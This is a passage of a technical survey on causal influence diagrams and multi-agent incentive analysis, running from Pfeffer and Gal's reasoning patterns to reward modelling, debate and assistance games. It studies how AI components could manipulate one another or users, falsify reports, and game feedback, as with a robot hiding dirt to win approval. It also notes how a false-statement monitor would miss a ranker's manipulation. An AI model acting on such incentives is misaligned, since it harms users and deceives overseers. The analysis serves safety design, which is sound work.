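A search tool that earns the same reward for accurate and inaccurate documents has no reason to prefer either. A relevance graph cannot show this, because it records only whose decision rules an agent would need to know to choose well. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) identifies four "reasoning patterns", at least one of which must hold for an agent to care about its own decision. Each pattern corresponds to a set of paths in a MAID.

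Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, a paper first presented in 2008, call a decision motivated if the agent's expected reward can depend on what it does there. Formally, agent $i$'s decision $D$ is motivated if there are two actions $d_1$ and $d_2$ and an observation $o$ for which

$$EU_i(d_1, \pi_{-D} \mid o) \neq EU_i(d_2, \pi_{-D} \mid o),$$

where $\pi_{-D}$ stands for the rules at all the other decisions. If the two sides are equal for every observation and every pair of actions, the agent might as well toss a coin.

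### Four ways for a choice to reach a reward

The simplest pattern, direct effect, holds if a path along the arrows leads from $D$ to one of the agent's own rewards without passing through another decision. For example, someone who takes an umbrella stays dry whatever anyone else does. Both components in the running example have this reason to care. The notifier loses reward for each message through $N \to U_N$, and the ranker earns 3 for balanced content through $R \to U_R$.

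In all the other patterns, the first agent's decision, $D$, can affect its reward by influencing a second agent's decision, $D'$. These patterns require a path along the arrows from $D$ to $D'$ with no other decision in between, so that the first agent can affect what the second observes, and a path along the arrows from $D'$ to the first agent's reward. They differ in why the second agent would respond.

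In manipulation, the first agent changes what is best for the second. For this to happen, the graph must contain a path that follows the arrows from $D$ to the second agent's reward without passing through $D'$. An employer who offers a bonus for finishing early makes hard work more attractive to the worker, and profits from the work. The ranker can manipulate the notifier in the same way, because agitating the user makes a notification worth sending.

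Signalling requires the first agent to know something the second wants to know. For example, a manufacturer knows how reliable its washing machines are and chooses how long a warranty to offer. Buyers infer the machine's reliability from the warranty. In the graph, given what the second agent already observes, an open path must run backwards from the warranty choice $D$ to some earlier variable $C$, here the machine's reliability, and on to the second agent's reward. An open path must also connect $C$ to the first agent's own reward, given whatever else the first agent observes. A long warranty costs the maker of a bad machine more in repairs, so makers of good and bad machines have reason to choose differently.

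In a version with two AI components, the ranker can observe which users are about to cancel a subscription, and it loses reward when they do. The notifier would also benefit from this information, but it observes only the content that the ranker chose. If the ranker shows one type of content only to users who are about to cancel, the notifier can infer which users to message.

In the fourth pattern, revealing or denying, the first agent does not know $C$ but can change how much the second learns about it. A school that sets very easy exams leaves employers unable to tell strong pupils from weak ones, even if the school does not know which are which. The path starts along an arrow out of $D$, meets an arrow from $C$'s side at a collider (the exam result, in the school's case), and continues to the second agent's reward. It is open because the second agent observes the collider or something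 downstream of it.

A numerical example shows how two AI components could end up in this position. Suppose neither the ranker nor the notifier can see which users are about to leave, but the notifier sees the content and whether the user clicks. With balanced content, 90% of users who are about to leave ignore the page, compared with 20% of the others. Everyone clicks on sensational content, so clicks there don't help the notifier identify who is about to leave. The notifier loses 1 for each message it sends and 2 for each user about to leave whom it doesn't message, so it sends a message when the user is more than 50% likely to leave.

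| Share of users about to leave | Content | Share who get a notification | Ranker's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Balanced | 62% | 3 + 6.2 = 9.2 |
| 60% | Sensational | 100% | 10 |
| 40% | Balanced | 48% | 3 + 4.8 = 7.8 |
| 40% | Sensational | 0% | 0 |

In the same graph, the ranker may do better by withholding information from the notifier or by revealing it, depending on how many users are about to leave. If most are, an uninformed notifier messages everyone, and the ranker does better by withholding the information. An uninformed notifier messages nobody when most users are staying, and the ranker then does better by revealing it.

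Antos and Pfeffer, in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games*, add that the two agents in this last pattern can be the same agent at different times. The pattern then describes exploration, in which an agent acts now to know more later.

### When no pattern holds

Pfeffer and Gal prove that if none of these four patterns holds for a decision, the agent has the same expected reward whatever it does there. The theorem assumes that every agent plays a "well-distinguishing" strategy, meaning that it treats two observations differently only if the difference matters to its reward. Every game still has at least one Nash equilibrium under this restriction.

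The assumption matters because an agent can care about a choice just because another agent reacts to it for no good reason. Suppose the ranker earned nothing for balanced content and content had no effect on anyone's mood, but the notifier could see the content. The ranker could then affect what the notifier observed, and the notifier could affect the ranker's reward, but the content would not affect the notifier's own reward. No pattern holds in this case, but if the notifier had learned a spurious correlation from its training data and sent more messages after sensational content, the ranker would still gain by showing more of it.

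Antos and Pfeffer consider the assumption reasonable for computational agents but are less sure about people, who may respond to irrelevant signals. It also seems doubtful for trained neural networks, since training does little to stop a model from using an input that happens to predict reward in its data. An analyst who finds no pattern can therefore conclude that a component has no reason to prefer one decision over another only if the other components ignore irrelevant inputs.

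Conversely, Pfeffer and Gal show that if a pattern holds, the agent cares about its decision for at least some payoffs and probabilities on that graph. The result doesn't guarantee this for all payoffs and probabilities, which is also a weakness of the completeness theorem for strategic relevance.

### The ranker's reasons

The ranker's path $R \to S \to N \to U_R$ is the first half of a manipulation pattern. The path $R \to S \to U_N$ completes it by giving the notifier a reason to respond. The ranker also affects its own reward directly, and this direct-effect pattern and the manipulation pattern give it opposing incentives. The table lists the arrows each pattern depends on.

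| Pattern | Does it hold for the ranker? | What decides this |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Yes | It would fail without $R \to U_R$. |
| Manipulation | Yes | It would fail without any one of $R \to S$, $S \to N$, $N \to U_R$ or $S \to U_N$. |
| Signalling | No | No arrow runs into $R$, so the ranker has no information to pass on. |
| Revealing or denying | No | Only $R$ has an arrow into $S$, so the user's mood carries no news of any other hidden variable. |

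The last two answers could easily change as engineers add features. Signalling would become possible if the ranker received the user's browsing history, and that history affected both rewards but was hidden from the notifier. If some lasting trait of the user influenced both the mood and the notifier's reward, there would be a path for revealing or denying, even though the ranker could not observe the trait. The notifier has only a direct effect, because no path along the arrows leads from its decision to the ranker's.

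An agent can manipulate another in this sense without anyone believing anything false. The notifier observes the user's mood correctly and chooses the best response to it. It does not rely on the ranker, so learning how the ranker works would not change the messages it sends. Deception, which researchers later defined formally for MAIDs, involves causing another agent to hold a false belief. A monitor that looked only for false statements between components would miss the ranker's manipulation.

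The graphical term "manipulation" is also morally neutral. The employer who pays a bonus counts as manipulating the worker, although most people would call that an ordinary contract. Signalling and denying come closer to deception because they work through the second agent's beliefs, but a long warranty on a reliable machine leads buyers to conclude correctly that it is reliable. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) uses the term differently. In one of its examples, player A picks the move with the best guaranteed payoff, and player B raises its own payoff from 2 to 3 by disclosing information that changes A's choice. The paper calls this manipulation, whereas in Pfeffer and Gal's scheme it would be closer to signalling.

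### Finding the patterns and simplifying games

A person can check five nodes by eye, but a larger diagram needs an algorithm. The one that Antos and Pfeffer designed starts by assuming that every decision has at least one pattern, and then removes those that turn out not to:

1. Test each decision for the four patterns by searching for the required paths. Any other decision on a path counts as a link only if it still has a pattern of its own.
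2. If a decision has no pattern, replace it with a chance node that picks every action with equal probability, and delete all arrows into it.
3. Repeat until no more decisions drop out.
4. Delete information edges that agents can ignore, using Milch and Koller's method.
5. Return to step 1, and stop when a full round changes nothing.

The repetition is necessary because one removal can cause others. If an agent no longer has a reason to choose its message carefully, the recipient learns nothing from the message, and a third agent may lose its only reason to influence the recipient. Antos and Pfeffer prove that the order of removal does not affect the final diagram. The worst-case running time is proportional to d²n²e, where d is the number of decisions, n the number of nodes and e the number of arrows. This bound grows much more slowly than game trees, which grow exponentially.

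They illustrate the savings with a card game. Player A sees a card that is high, medium or low, and tells B what it is, truthfully or not. B wins \$10 for guessing the card. A receives \$10 if B guesses high, \$5 if B guesses medium and \$2 if B guesses low, regardless of the actual card. Player C also sees the card and wins \$10 for correctly predicting B's guess. B sees C's prediction before guessing.

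Antos and Pfeffer argue that A's payoff does not depend on the card, so A has no reason to report it truthfully and B should ignore the report. C then has no use for the card either, and B can ignore C as well. This reduces the game tree from $3^4 = 81$ leaves to two trees of nine leaves each, one for B and one for C. With ten players in C's role, the full tree would have $3^{13}$ leaves, or about 1.6 million, and the simplified game would have eleven trees of nine leaves each.

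However, Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, warn that the procedure, like Milch and Koller's edge deletions, can discard equilibria that are better for the players. In the card game, for example, suppose C always names the true card and B always repeats what C says. B guesses correctly every time, C's prediction is always right, and neither can gain by changing strategy. In the simplified game, B can guess correctly only a third of the time. The simplification loses the better equilibrium because, if B repeats whatever C says, C wins no matter what it says, so a well-distinguishing C would not use the card.

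### From patterns to advice and suspicion

If the algorithm lists every pattern instead of stopping at the first, its output can also suggest motives that are hard to spot. Antos and Pfeffer ran it on a game in which an employer makes a worker two successive offers, and the worker's performance on the first job affects a reputation that the employer consults before the second. One pattern it found was manipulation, in which the worker can work hard at first to earn a generous second offer and then slack off. Another was revealing by the employer. A very high first offer might make every worker try hard, so the employer would learn little, whereas a moderate offer would help separate good workers from bad. Antos and Pfeffer supplied these interpretations themselves, because the algorithm finds only the paths.

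They then tested whether such lists help people. In an experiment published in 2009, a "principal" could give coloured chips to an "agent", who could spend them to move across a board towards a goal. The principal always wanted the agent to get close to the goal. Some agents wanted this too, but others only wanted to keep chips. The principal did not know which type it faced. Each pair played repeated rounds, with a 10% chance of stopping after each one.

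Half of the 18 subjects could ask a computer for advice about a particular move. The advice gave a separate score for each pattern but did not recommend a move. A principal would learn how much it would lose by making a transfer, how much it should gain from the agent's response, and how much the next round should improve because of what the response revealed about the agent's type. Subjects with access to advice scored 37% higher than the others, relative to the average for the roles they played.

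However, Antos and Pfeffer did not find that the players' total payoffs generally rose, and subjects without advice did worse against opponents who had it, so some of the benefit may have come at the other player's expense. The experiment also does not show how much the patterns themselves contributed, because the advice gave principals the current probability that the agent wanted to reach the goal, which would be useful to anyone.

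For the ranker, the same scoring method gives balanced content 3 points for direct effect and sensational content 6 points for manipulation. The two scores add up in this example, but they might not when the parts of the diagram that produce them overlap.

*Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extended the theory to games in which players have private information and may disagree about what game they are playing. Its example is an intelligence agency whose members collect, summarise and pass on reports. Either none of the members or exactly two are working against the agency. An analyst who wanted to know which pairs to worry about would normally have to compute every equilibrium and compare each one with the members' behaviour. With the reasoning patterns, the analyst can identify which members could benefit from manipulating, signalling or withholding, and which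 reports they would have reason to falsify, without knowing the exact payoffs. *Human Factors in Computer Decision-Making* (Antos, 2011) describes this as determining, without solving the game, whether one player would want to lie to another. For a chain of AI components that summarise each other's work, the same analysis could help an engineer decide which outputs to check first, though it would not show that any component had misreported anything.

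## 2019 to 2021: what a single optimiser wants to observe and control

An engineer can use reasoning patterns to find out whether a component has any reason to prefer one choice over another. To protect a particular variable, such as a user's mood, the engineer also needs to know whether the component would gain by observing or changing that variable.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) used influence diagrams, a tool for helping people choose, to predict what an AI system that makes a single decision would do if training made it good at choosing. It gave graphical tests for two incentives, one to observe a variable and one to control it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) added two more incentives, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) brought all four together.

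Their main safety example is an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They don't want the algorithm to polarise the user so that clicks become easier to predict. The diagram has these arrows:

- The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the algorithm observes before choosing posts.
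- The original opinions and the posts both affect the user's later, influenced opinions.
- The posts and the influenced opinions both affect clicks.

This is a causal influence diagram, in which every arrow runs from cause to effect. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) shows why this matters. Suppose a decision $D$ sets a variable $W$ equal to $D$, and the reward is $W + D$. An analyst could also write the reward as $2D$ and leave out the arrow from $W$ to the reward. Both diagrams give the same rewards under every policy. But if $W$ really does affect the reward, the agent has a reason to control $W$, which only the first diagram shows.

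A graph "admits" an incentive if some set of payoffs and probabilities on it produces the incentive. For each of the four tests, Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits the corresponding incentive if and only if it passes the test. As with the test for strategic relevance, a fail rules out the incentive for any payoffs and probabilities, but after a pass, whether the incentive is present depends on their values.

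### Value of information

The value of information of a variable $X$ is the most an agent can expect to earn if it observes $X$ before deciding, minus the most it can expect if it does not:

$$V^*_{X \to D} - V^*_{X \not\to D}.$$

A player wins 1 for correctly naming the side a fair coin landed on. The player's expected winnings are 0.5 without looking at the coin and 1 after looking, so seeing it is worth 0.5.

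The test applies only to variables that are not descendants of the decision, since an agent cannot observe the consequences of an action before taking it. To test a variable $X$, the analyst adds an arrow from $X$ to the decision if there is none, then applies the condition that Milch and Koller used for ignorable observations. $X$ passes if, given the decision and the agent's other observations, an open path connects it to a reward that the decision can affect.

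Without such a path, $X$ gives no further information about any reward the agent can influence. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, based on a step count from a fitness tracker. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone has no value to a system that already has the step count. The user's actual physical activity would be valuable to know, but the system cannot measure it.

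Proving that an open path can always make information valuable is harder. An open path guarantees only that the reward may depend on $X$, whereas valuable information has to change which action is best. An attempted proof from 1999 lacked this step. Everitt and colleagues supply it by building a small guessing game along the path. In the simplest case, $X$ reveals a coin toss, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the coin. If the path contains colliders, each one shows whether two neighbouring hidden coins match. The agent has to name the last coin, which it can work out by following the chain from $X$ but can only guess if it doesn't observe $X$.

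In the content example, both the original opinions and the model of them pass the test. The algorithm observes only the model, but it would do better if it observed the opinions directly.

### Response incentives

An engineer may also want to know which changes in the world an optimal agent's decision will follow. To define this, Everitt and colleagues treat every variable except the decision as a fixed function of its parents and a random term of its own. One can then hold all the random terms $\varepsilon$ fixed and ask what the agent would have done if $X$ alone had been set to another value $x$. A policy responds to $X$ if

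$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

for some $x$ and some $\varepsilon$. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to it.

To test whether a graph admits a response incentive on $X$, the analyst first deletes the information edges that fail the test for value of information. The graph admits the incentive if a directed path still leads from $X$ to the decision. The deleted edges carry observations the agent can ignore, so a change in $X$ that reaches the agent only through them need not affect an optimal decision.

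Another example from the 2021 paper shows how a response incentive differs from value of information. A university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In this imaginary population, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and gender has no effect on grades. An optimal predictor ignores gender but uses the school, so its predictions respond to race. Observing race as well would not improve those predictions, because the predictor already has the school as an input. If the university hides the school from the predictor, the response incentive disappears, but race now has value of information. Checking whether race has value of information would therefore miss the unfairness in the first design and flag the second.

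Some response incentives are desirable. For instance, designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button, but if the graph admits no response incentive on the button, some optimal policy ignores it.

### Value of control and control incentives

A variable has value of control if the agent could earn more by choosing how that variable behaves:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_g].$$

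Here $g$ is a new rule that sets $X$ using only the values of its parents, and $U_g$ is the reward when $X$ follows $g$. The graph admits value of control if a directed path from $X$ to a reward remains after deleting the useless information edges. The test needs no d-separation check after that deletion, because changing $X$ can affect only variables downstream of it.

Every variable in the content example passes this test. The algorithm would gain from controlling the user's original opinions, although it cannot change them. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that this concept overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour. By this standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so.

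Their alternative, which the 2021 paper calls an instrumental control incentive, covers only influence that the agent actually has. Take an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and an alternative action $d$. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have had under $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward if $X$ took that value while the agent's real action stayed the same in every other respect. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, after some observation $o$ and for some $d$,

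$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

under every optimal policy. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, explain this by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy acts on the world only through $X$, and the other acts through every other route. If the first copy affects the reward, there is a control incentive on $X$.

This test is the simplest of the four. It requires $X$ to lie on a directed path from the decision to one of the agent's rewards. If the decision cannot reach $X$, or $X$ cannot reach the reward, replacing $X$ with $X_d$ has no effect on the reward. If there is such a path, each variable on it can be set to copy the one before, so that the agent's reward equals its action.

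| Variable in the content example | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of those opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows what worries the designers, which is that the algorithm can get clicks by changing the user's opinions. For example, a recommender might show posts that provoke strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

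Control incentives leave out side effects. If the best posts changed the user's opinions but this did not affect clicks, there would be no control incentive on opinions, even though the user would be just as affected. The tests also do not measure how strong an incentive is, so one worth a thousandth of a click looks the same on the graph as one that dominates the algorithm's behaviour.

### Several decisions by one agent

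Most AI systems act more than once. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extended the test for value of information to one agent with several decisions. The extension assumes sufficient recall, meaning the agent can find its best rule at each decision without knowing the rules it followed earlier. In a relevance graph, this means that no decision relies on an earlier one.

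The test deletes useless information edges one at a time until no useless ones are left, because deleting one edge can make another observation useless. The order of deletion does not affect the result. Observing a chance variable is valuable for some payoffs and probabilities exactly when its edge remains.

The guessing game from the single-decision proof no longer works here, because the agent may also be able to see the coin at a later decision and name it then, whatever it did at the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore add a separate task at the later decision, where the agent must report one digit of a hidden two-digit string and state which digit it is reporting. The agent sees only one of the digits at that point, and its first decision determines which. The report then reveals what the agent chose at the first decision, and the agent earns an extra point if that choice matches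 the coin. To collect both points every time, the agent has to see the coin at the first decision. With more decisions, the proof nests such tasks inside one another.

The result does not cover the value of remembering one's own actions. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, observes the first when making the second, and both affect the reward. The edge from the first decision to the second passes the test, but the agent can choose both actions in advance, so it gains nothing by remembering the first.

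It also does not cover agents without sufficient recall. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed, writes a note, forgets the result, and must then name it after reading the note. The note raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1. However, the best way to read the note depends on how the agent writes it, and the best way to write it depends on how the agent will read it. A language model that receives only a summary of its own earlier call is in a similar position. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) reports that no existing test could determine whether an observation is valuable even in this simple graph. It proves that observations can be valuable in a wide class of such graphs, but a complete test is still missing. One obstacle to proving such a test complete is that an agent can choose two other actions so that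 neither reveals an observation by itself but the two together do, and a later decision can then recover the observation without seeing it directly.

Even the definitions of the other incentives become ambiguous. In an example from Carey's thesis, two decisions set the two digits of a lock that opens at 9, 9. There is a control incentive on the second digit if the first decision picks 9, but not if it picks 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the second decision does. An analyst therefore has to specify the rules the other decisions follow. Carey proves that if the analyst treats all the other decisions as chance nodes, the single-decision tests can still rule out response and control incentives, whatever those rules are. Nobody has yet proved how much more a test designed for several decisions could rule out.

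### Freezing the other components

The same device lets an analyst study one component of a larger system. The analyst replaces every other component's decision with a chance node whose probability table is that component's current decision rule, and deletes the other components' rewards. This leaves a diagram with one agent. Van Merwijk and colleagues apply this method to a human who suggests actions to an AI system. They assume that the human's policy is already fixed and show that each suggestion can be valuable to the system as information about its reward.

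The table lists the incentives that the ranker-and-notifier diagram admits when the analyst holds one component fixed and examines the other. It omits each component's own reward.

| | Ranker, with the notifier frozen | Notifier, with the ranker frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | None | User's state |
| Response incentive | None | User's state, ranker's content |
| Value of control | User's state, notification | User's state, ranker's content |
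| Control incentive | User's state, notification | None |

The notifier is like the grade predictor. It responds to the ranker's content through the user's mood, but it would gain nothing by seeing the content as well. It would gain from controlling the content, but has no way to do so.

The ranker has a control incentive on the user's state because of the path $R \to S \to N \to U_R$. With the notifier fixed at its best rule, which is to message only agitated users, the ranker shows sensational content and its expected utility is 8. If it still showed sensational content but users' moods were what balanced content would have produced, only 20% of users would get a notification, and the ranker's expected utility would be 2. This difference confirms that the control incentive exists at the actual numbers.

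If each notification earned the ranker 4 points instead of 10, it would choose balanced content, for an expected total of 3.8 points. If users had the moods that sensational content produces, the same choice would earn 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. These amounts also differ, so the control incentive remains, but the ranker does not act on it. It can agitate more users only by choosing sensational content, which would lose the 3 points for balanced content and gain 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from extra notifications.

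For a notification bonus of $b$, the ranker prefers sensational content when $0.6b > 3$, that is, when the bonus exceeds 5. This threshold also depends on the notifier. If the notifier messages agitated users with probability $p_a$ and calm users with a lower probability $p_c$, the threshold is

$$\frac{5}{p_a - p_c}.$$

A notifier that messages agitated users only 50 percentage points more often than calm ones would raise it to 10. An engineer who froze a half-trained notifier could therefore conclude that the ranker was safe, and be wrong once the notifier finished training.

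Everitt, Fox and colleagues say that an analyst can use the single-decision tests in a system with several agents, provided no other agent adapts to the change being considered. The relevance graph helps to check this. The notifier's best rule does not depend on the ranker's, so a change to the ranker's reward gives a fully trained notifier no reason to adapt. But the ranker's best rule does depend on the notifier's, so the ranker will adapt if the notifier's rule changes.

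### When more information makes a component worse off

Suppose an engineer is deciding whether the notifier should see the user's state. Without the arrow $S \to N$, the notifier has to treat everyone alike. Its expected payoff is −1 if it always sends a message and −2 times the share of agitated users if it always holds. The ranker can no longer affect how often notifications go out, so it does best with balanced content whatever the notifier does. With 20% of users agitated, holding has an expected payoff of −0.4 for the notifier, which is better than −1.

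| What the notifier sees | Ranker's content | Notifier's best rule | Notifier's expected reward | Ranker's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Balanced | Hold | −0.4 | 3 |
| User's state, with the ranker frozen | Balanced | Send only to agitated users | −0.2 | 5 |
| User's state, once the ranker adapts | Sensational | Send only to agitated users | −0.8 | 8 |

The information is worth 0.2 to the notifier while the ranker is frozen, but −0.4 once the ranker adapts. Freezing the ranker at sensational content instead would not reveal this loss. A notifier without the information would then message everyone and expect −1, so the information would again seem to be worth −0.8 − (−1) = 0.2.

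A single agent is never worse off for observing more, because it can ignore what it sees. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that when other agents are present, extra information can lower an agent's expected reward, because the others may behave differently if they know the agent has it. The notifier would benefit from committing to ignore the user's state, but it could not keep that commitment, and the ranker benefits from the notifier's predictable reaction. Removing the arrow has the same effect as the commitment.

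The ranker's threshold determines whether the information helps or harms the notifier. If the notification bonus is below 5, the ranker keeps showing balanced content and the notifier gains 0.2, but if the bonus is above 5, the notifier loses 0.4. The notifier's reward function is the same in both cases, so its team could not tell them apart by studying the notifier alone. Even with a bonus above 5, a trial that ended before anyone retrained the ranker would show a gain of 0.2.

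Value of control and control incentives raise the same difficulty, because their definitions also compare the real system with a hypothetical one to which other agents might adapt. Everitt, Fox and colleagues say response incentives avoid this difficulty, because their definition changes a variable only after the policies are fixed.

### What the graph shows after the cut

Removing the notifier's view of the user also changes the relevance graph, which could mislead an analyst. The original graph has a single arrow, from $R$ to $N$. The cut opens the path from the ranker's rule through the content and the user's state to the notifier's reward. The notifier's best decision now depends on the ranker's rule, because holding is best after balanced content and sending is best after sensational content. The test also still reports that the ranker relies on the notifier, because the notifier's decision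 feeds into the ranker's reward. The relevance graph is now a cycle, so the divide-and-conquer algorithm would solve both decisions together.

With these payoffs, balanced content earns the ranker 3 more than sensational content no matter how many messages the notifier sends. The ranker's best action therefore never depends on the notifier, so there is no real cycle, and an analyst can solve the ranker first and then the notifier.

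The false arrow comes from drawing the ranker's reward as one node, which does not show that the reward is the sum of two parts. The analyst can instead split it into two utility nodes: a reward for content, with an arrow only from $R$, and a reward for notifications, with an arrow only from $N$. After the cut, the ranker's decision cannot affect the notification reward, so the test excludes it. The ranker then relies on no other component, and the cycle disappears. The split would make no difference in the original diagram, because content affects notifications there.

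The single-agent tests can also indicate incentives that strategic reasoning would rule out. Carey notes that if part of the environment is another optimiser, equilibrium restricts how it can behave, so a test designed for several agents should rule out more. Suppose the notifier sees the user's state but its reward depends only on its own action. It then has no reason to treat users differently, and the ranker's manipulation pattern fails because there is no arrow $S \to U_N$. But the path $R \to S \to N \to U_R$ remains, and the frozen-policy test still indicates a control incentive.

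Carey also warns of the opposite error. If another agent will learn about a policy and respond to it, the two policies can influence each other in ways the graph does not show. For example, after the cut, no path leads from the ranker's decision to its notification payment, so the graph admits no control incentive on the user's mood. But suppose that engineers regularly retrain the notifier on recent users, and that the ranker's training takes long-run results into account. If the ranker always shows sensational content, 80% of users become agitated. The notifier, which cannot tell which users are agitated, learns to message everyone, and the ranker earns 10 instead of 3. The ranker could earn even more, almost 11.5, by showing sensational content just over half the time, which is enough to make most users agitated.

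This is not a Nash equilibrium, because a ranker that treated the notifier's rule as fixed would switch back to balanced content. The ranker benefits from moving away from balanced content only if it can anticipate how the notifier will adapt. Work on causal games began to formalise this distinction for several agents in 2023.

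## 2019 to 2026: AI training schemes drawn as several agents

In the ranker and notifier example, the agents and their rewards are known from the start, but descriptions of real training schemes usually leave some of this open. Whoever draws the diagram has to decide which parts choose actions, which only pass information on, and what each reward depends on. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues made these decisions for the main proposals of the time for building advanced AI safely, so that readers could compare schemes that used quite different concepts.

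### Reward modelling and debate

In reward modelling, a system learns from the scores of a second model, which engineers train on human feedback because they cannot write down a good reward by hand. The diagram repeats the same nodes at each time step $i$: a state $S_i$, an action $A_i$, a reward $R_i$ and some feedback $D_i$. One more node, $\Theta$, stands for the human's preferences, which the system cannot observe. The feedback and the reward follow

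$$D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \ldots, S_i, A_i;\ \Theta), \qquad R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \ldots, D_{i-1}),$$

where $G$ is the process by which people produce feedback and $M$ is the reward model trained on the feedback so far.

The only agent in this drawing is the system that acts. Human preferences affect its reward only through the feedback, which depends on what the system has done. The first action can therefore affect the next reward along two paths. The designers want the system to use $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, in which it improves the state of the world. The other path, $A_1 \to D_1 \to R_2$, runs through the feedback, so the graph admits a control incentive on the feedback. For example, a cleaning robot might push dirt under a carpet and win approval that trains the reward model to score hidden dirt highly.

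Everitt and colleagues left the reward model out of the diagram for simplicity, but they had to keep the preferences, which explain why feedback given at different times is correlated. In recursive versions of the scheme, AI systems trained earlier help people give feedback. The diagram includes these assistants in $G$ because drawing them as agents seemed to complicate it without adding much insight. This omission matters more here because, if an assistant has its own reward, a diagram that reduces it to a probability table cannot show what it would gain by slanting the feedback.

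Debate needs two agents. It is meant for questions whose answers are hard to check, such as which climate policy will look best in 100 years. Two question-answering systems propose answers and argue for them, and the user rewards the more convincing one. In the diagram, each statement is a decision node, the user's judgement is a chance node, and each debater has its own utility node that depends on the judgement.

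Every path from a statement to a reward passes through the judgement, so both debaters have a possible control incentive on the judgement. Whether this incentive makes them truthful depends on the judgement's probability table. The same graph describes users who pick the more accurate of two answers 70% of the time, which rewards accuracy, and users who let a confident falsehood win 60% of the time, which doesn't. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the winning answer is correct.

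The graph shows how hard the debate is to solve. If the debaters have no private information and see every earlier statement, the last speaker relies on no one else's decision rule, and an analyst can solve the debate backwards from the last statement. Debaters who make their opening proposals simultaneously rely on each other's decision rules. If a debater has private information, the opponent also relies on that debater's decision rule, as in the card game.

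### Assistance games

In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward. The human knows the preferences that determine the reward, and the robot must infer them from the human's actions. The influence diagram represents the human and the robot as two agents with the same utility nodes.

The main difference from reward modelling is an arrow directly from the preferences to the reward, so dirt under the carpet lowers this robot's reward even if nobody finds it. The robot never observes the reward, so it may be unsure at the end how well it did. However, an engineer building such a robot would still have to give it some training signal, and a diagram of that training might again show preferences acting only through data.

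Hammond and colleagues drew an assistance game with three time steps and asked what the robot would want to respond to and control. They assumed that the human had already made two moves and the robot one. This left the robot's second action, $A^R_2$, as the only decision, so they could use the tests for single decisions.

The graph admits a response incentive on the human's preferences $P^H$ because of the path $P^H \to A^H_2 \to A^R_2$. The robot learns something about the reward from the human's latest action that it does not learn from its other observations, so the information edge is not removed as useless. The graph also admits a control incentive on the next state, $S_3$, because of the path $A^R_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. Designers would want both incentives, since a useful robot changes the world in ways that depend on what the human wants.

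Both results concern what the graph allows. Suppose the human is equally likely to want tea or coffee and reaches for the matching cup 90% of the time. A robot that earns 1 for making the right drink expects 0.9 if it makes the drink that matches the cup and 0.5 if it ignores the cup, so every optimal policy responds to the preference. If the human picks cups at random, the cup reveals nothing about the preference, so the robot cannot respond to it.

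The robot has no control incentive on the preferences themselves, because no arrow leads into $P^H$. The missing arrow is an assumption. If the robot were a recommender that could change what people want over several months, the engineer would have to add an arrow from its actions to their later preferences, and those preferences would lie on a path to its reward.

Fixing the earlier moves also leaves out much of what makes the game difficult. At the start, a human may choose an action partly to show the robot what they want, so the human's choice and the robot's interpretation of it depend on each other, just as the forgetful agent's writing and reading of its note do. Hammond and colleagues left incentive tests for several agents and several decisions to future work. One open question was whether an incentive should count if it appears in only some of the equilibria.

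### An actor and its critic

Sometimes a single learning algorithm contains two agents. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor learns from these predictions instead of from the reward itself. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, drew one step of this process with six nodes:

- $A$, the actor's decision.
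- $S$, the state that results from the action.
- $R$, the reward, which depends on the state.
- $Q$, the critic's decision, which is a list of predicted rewards, one for each action.
- $Y = Q(A)$, the prediction for the chosen action, which is the actor's utility.
- $W = -(R - Y)^2$, the critic's utility, which is highest when the prediction is exact.

(Because $Y$ is a utility node, a strict MAID would need a separate chance node to carry the prediction to $W$.)

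The actor and critic count as separate agents because the actor optimises for a high prediction from the critic, while the critic optimises only for the accuracy of that prediction, whether the reward is high or low.

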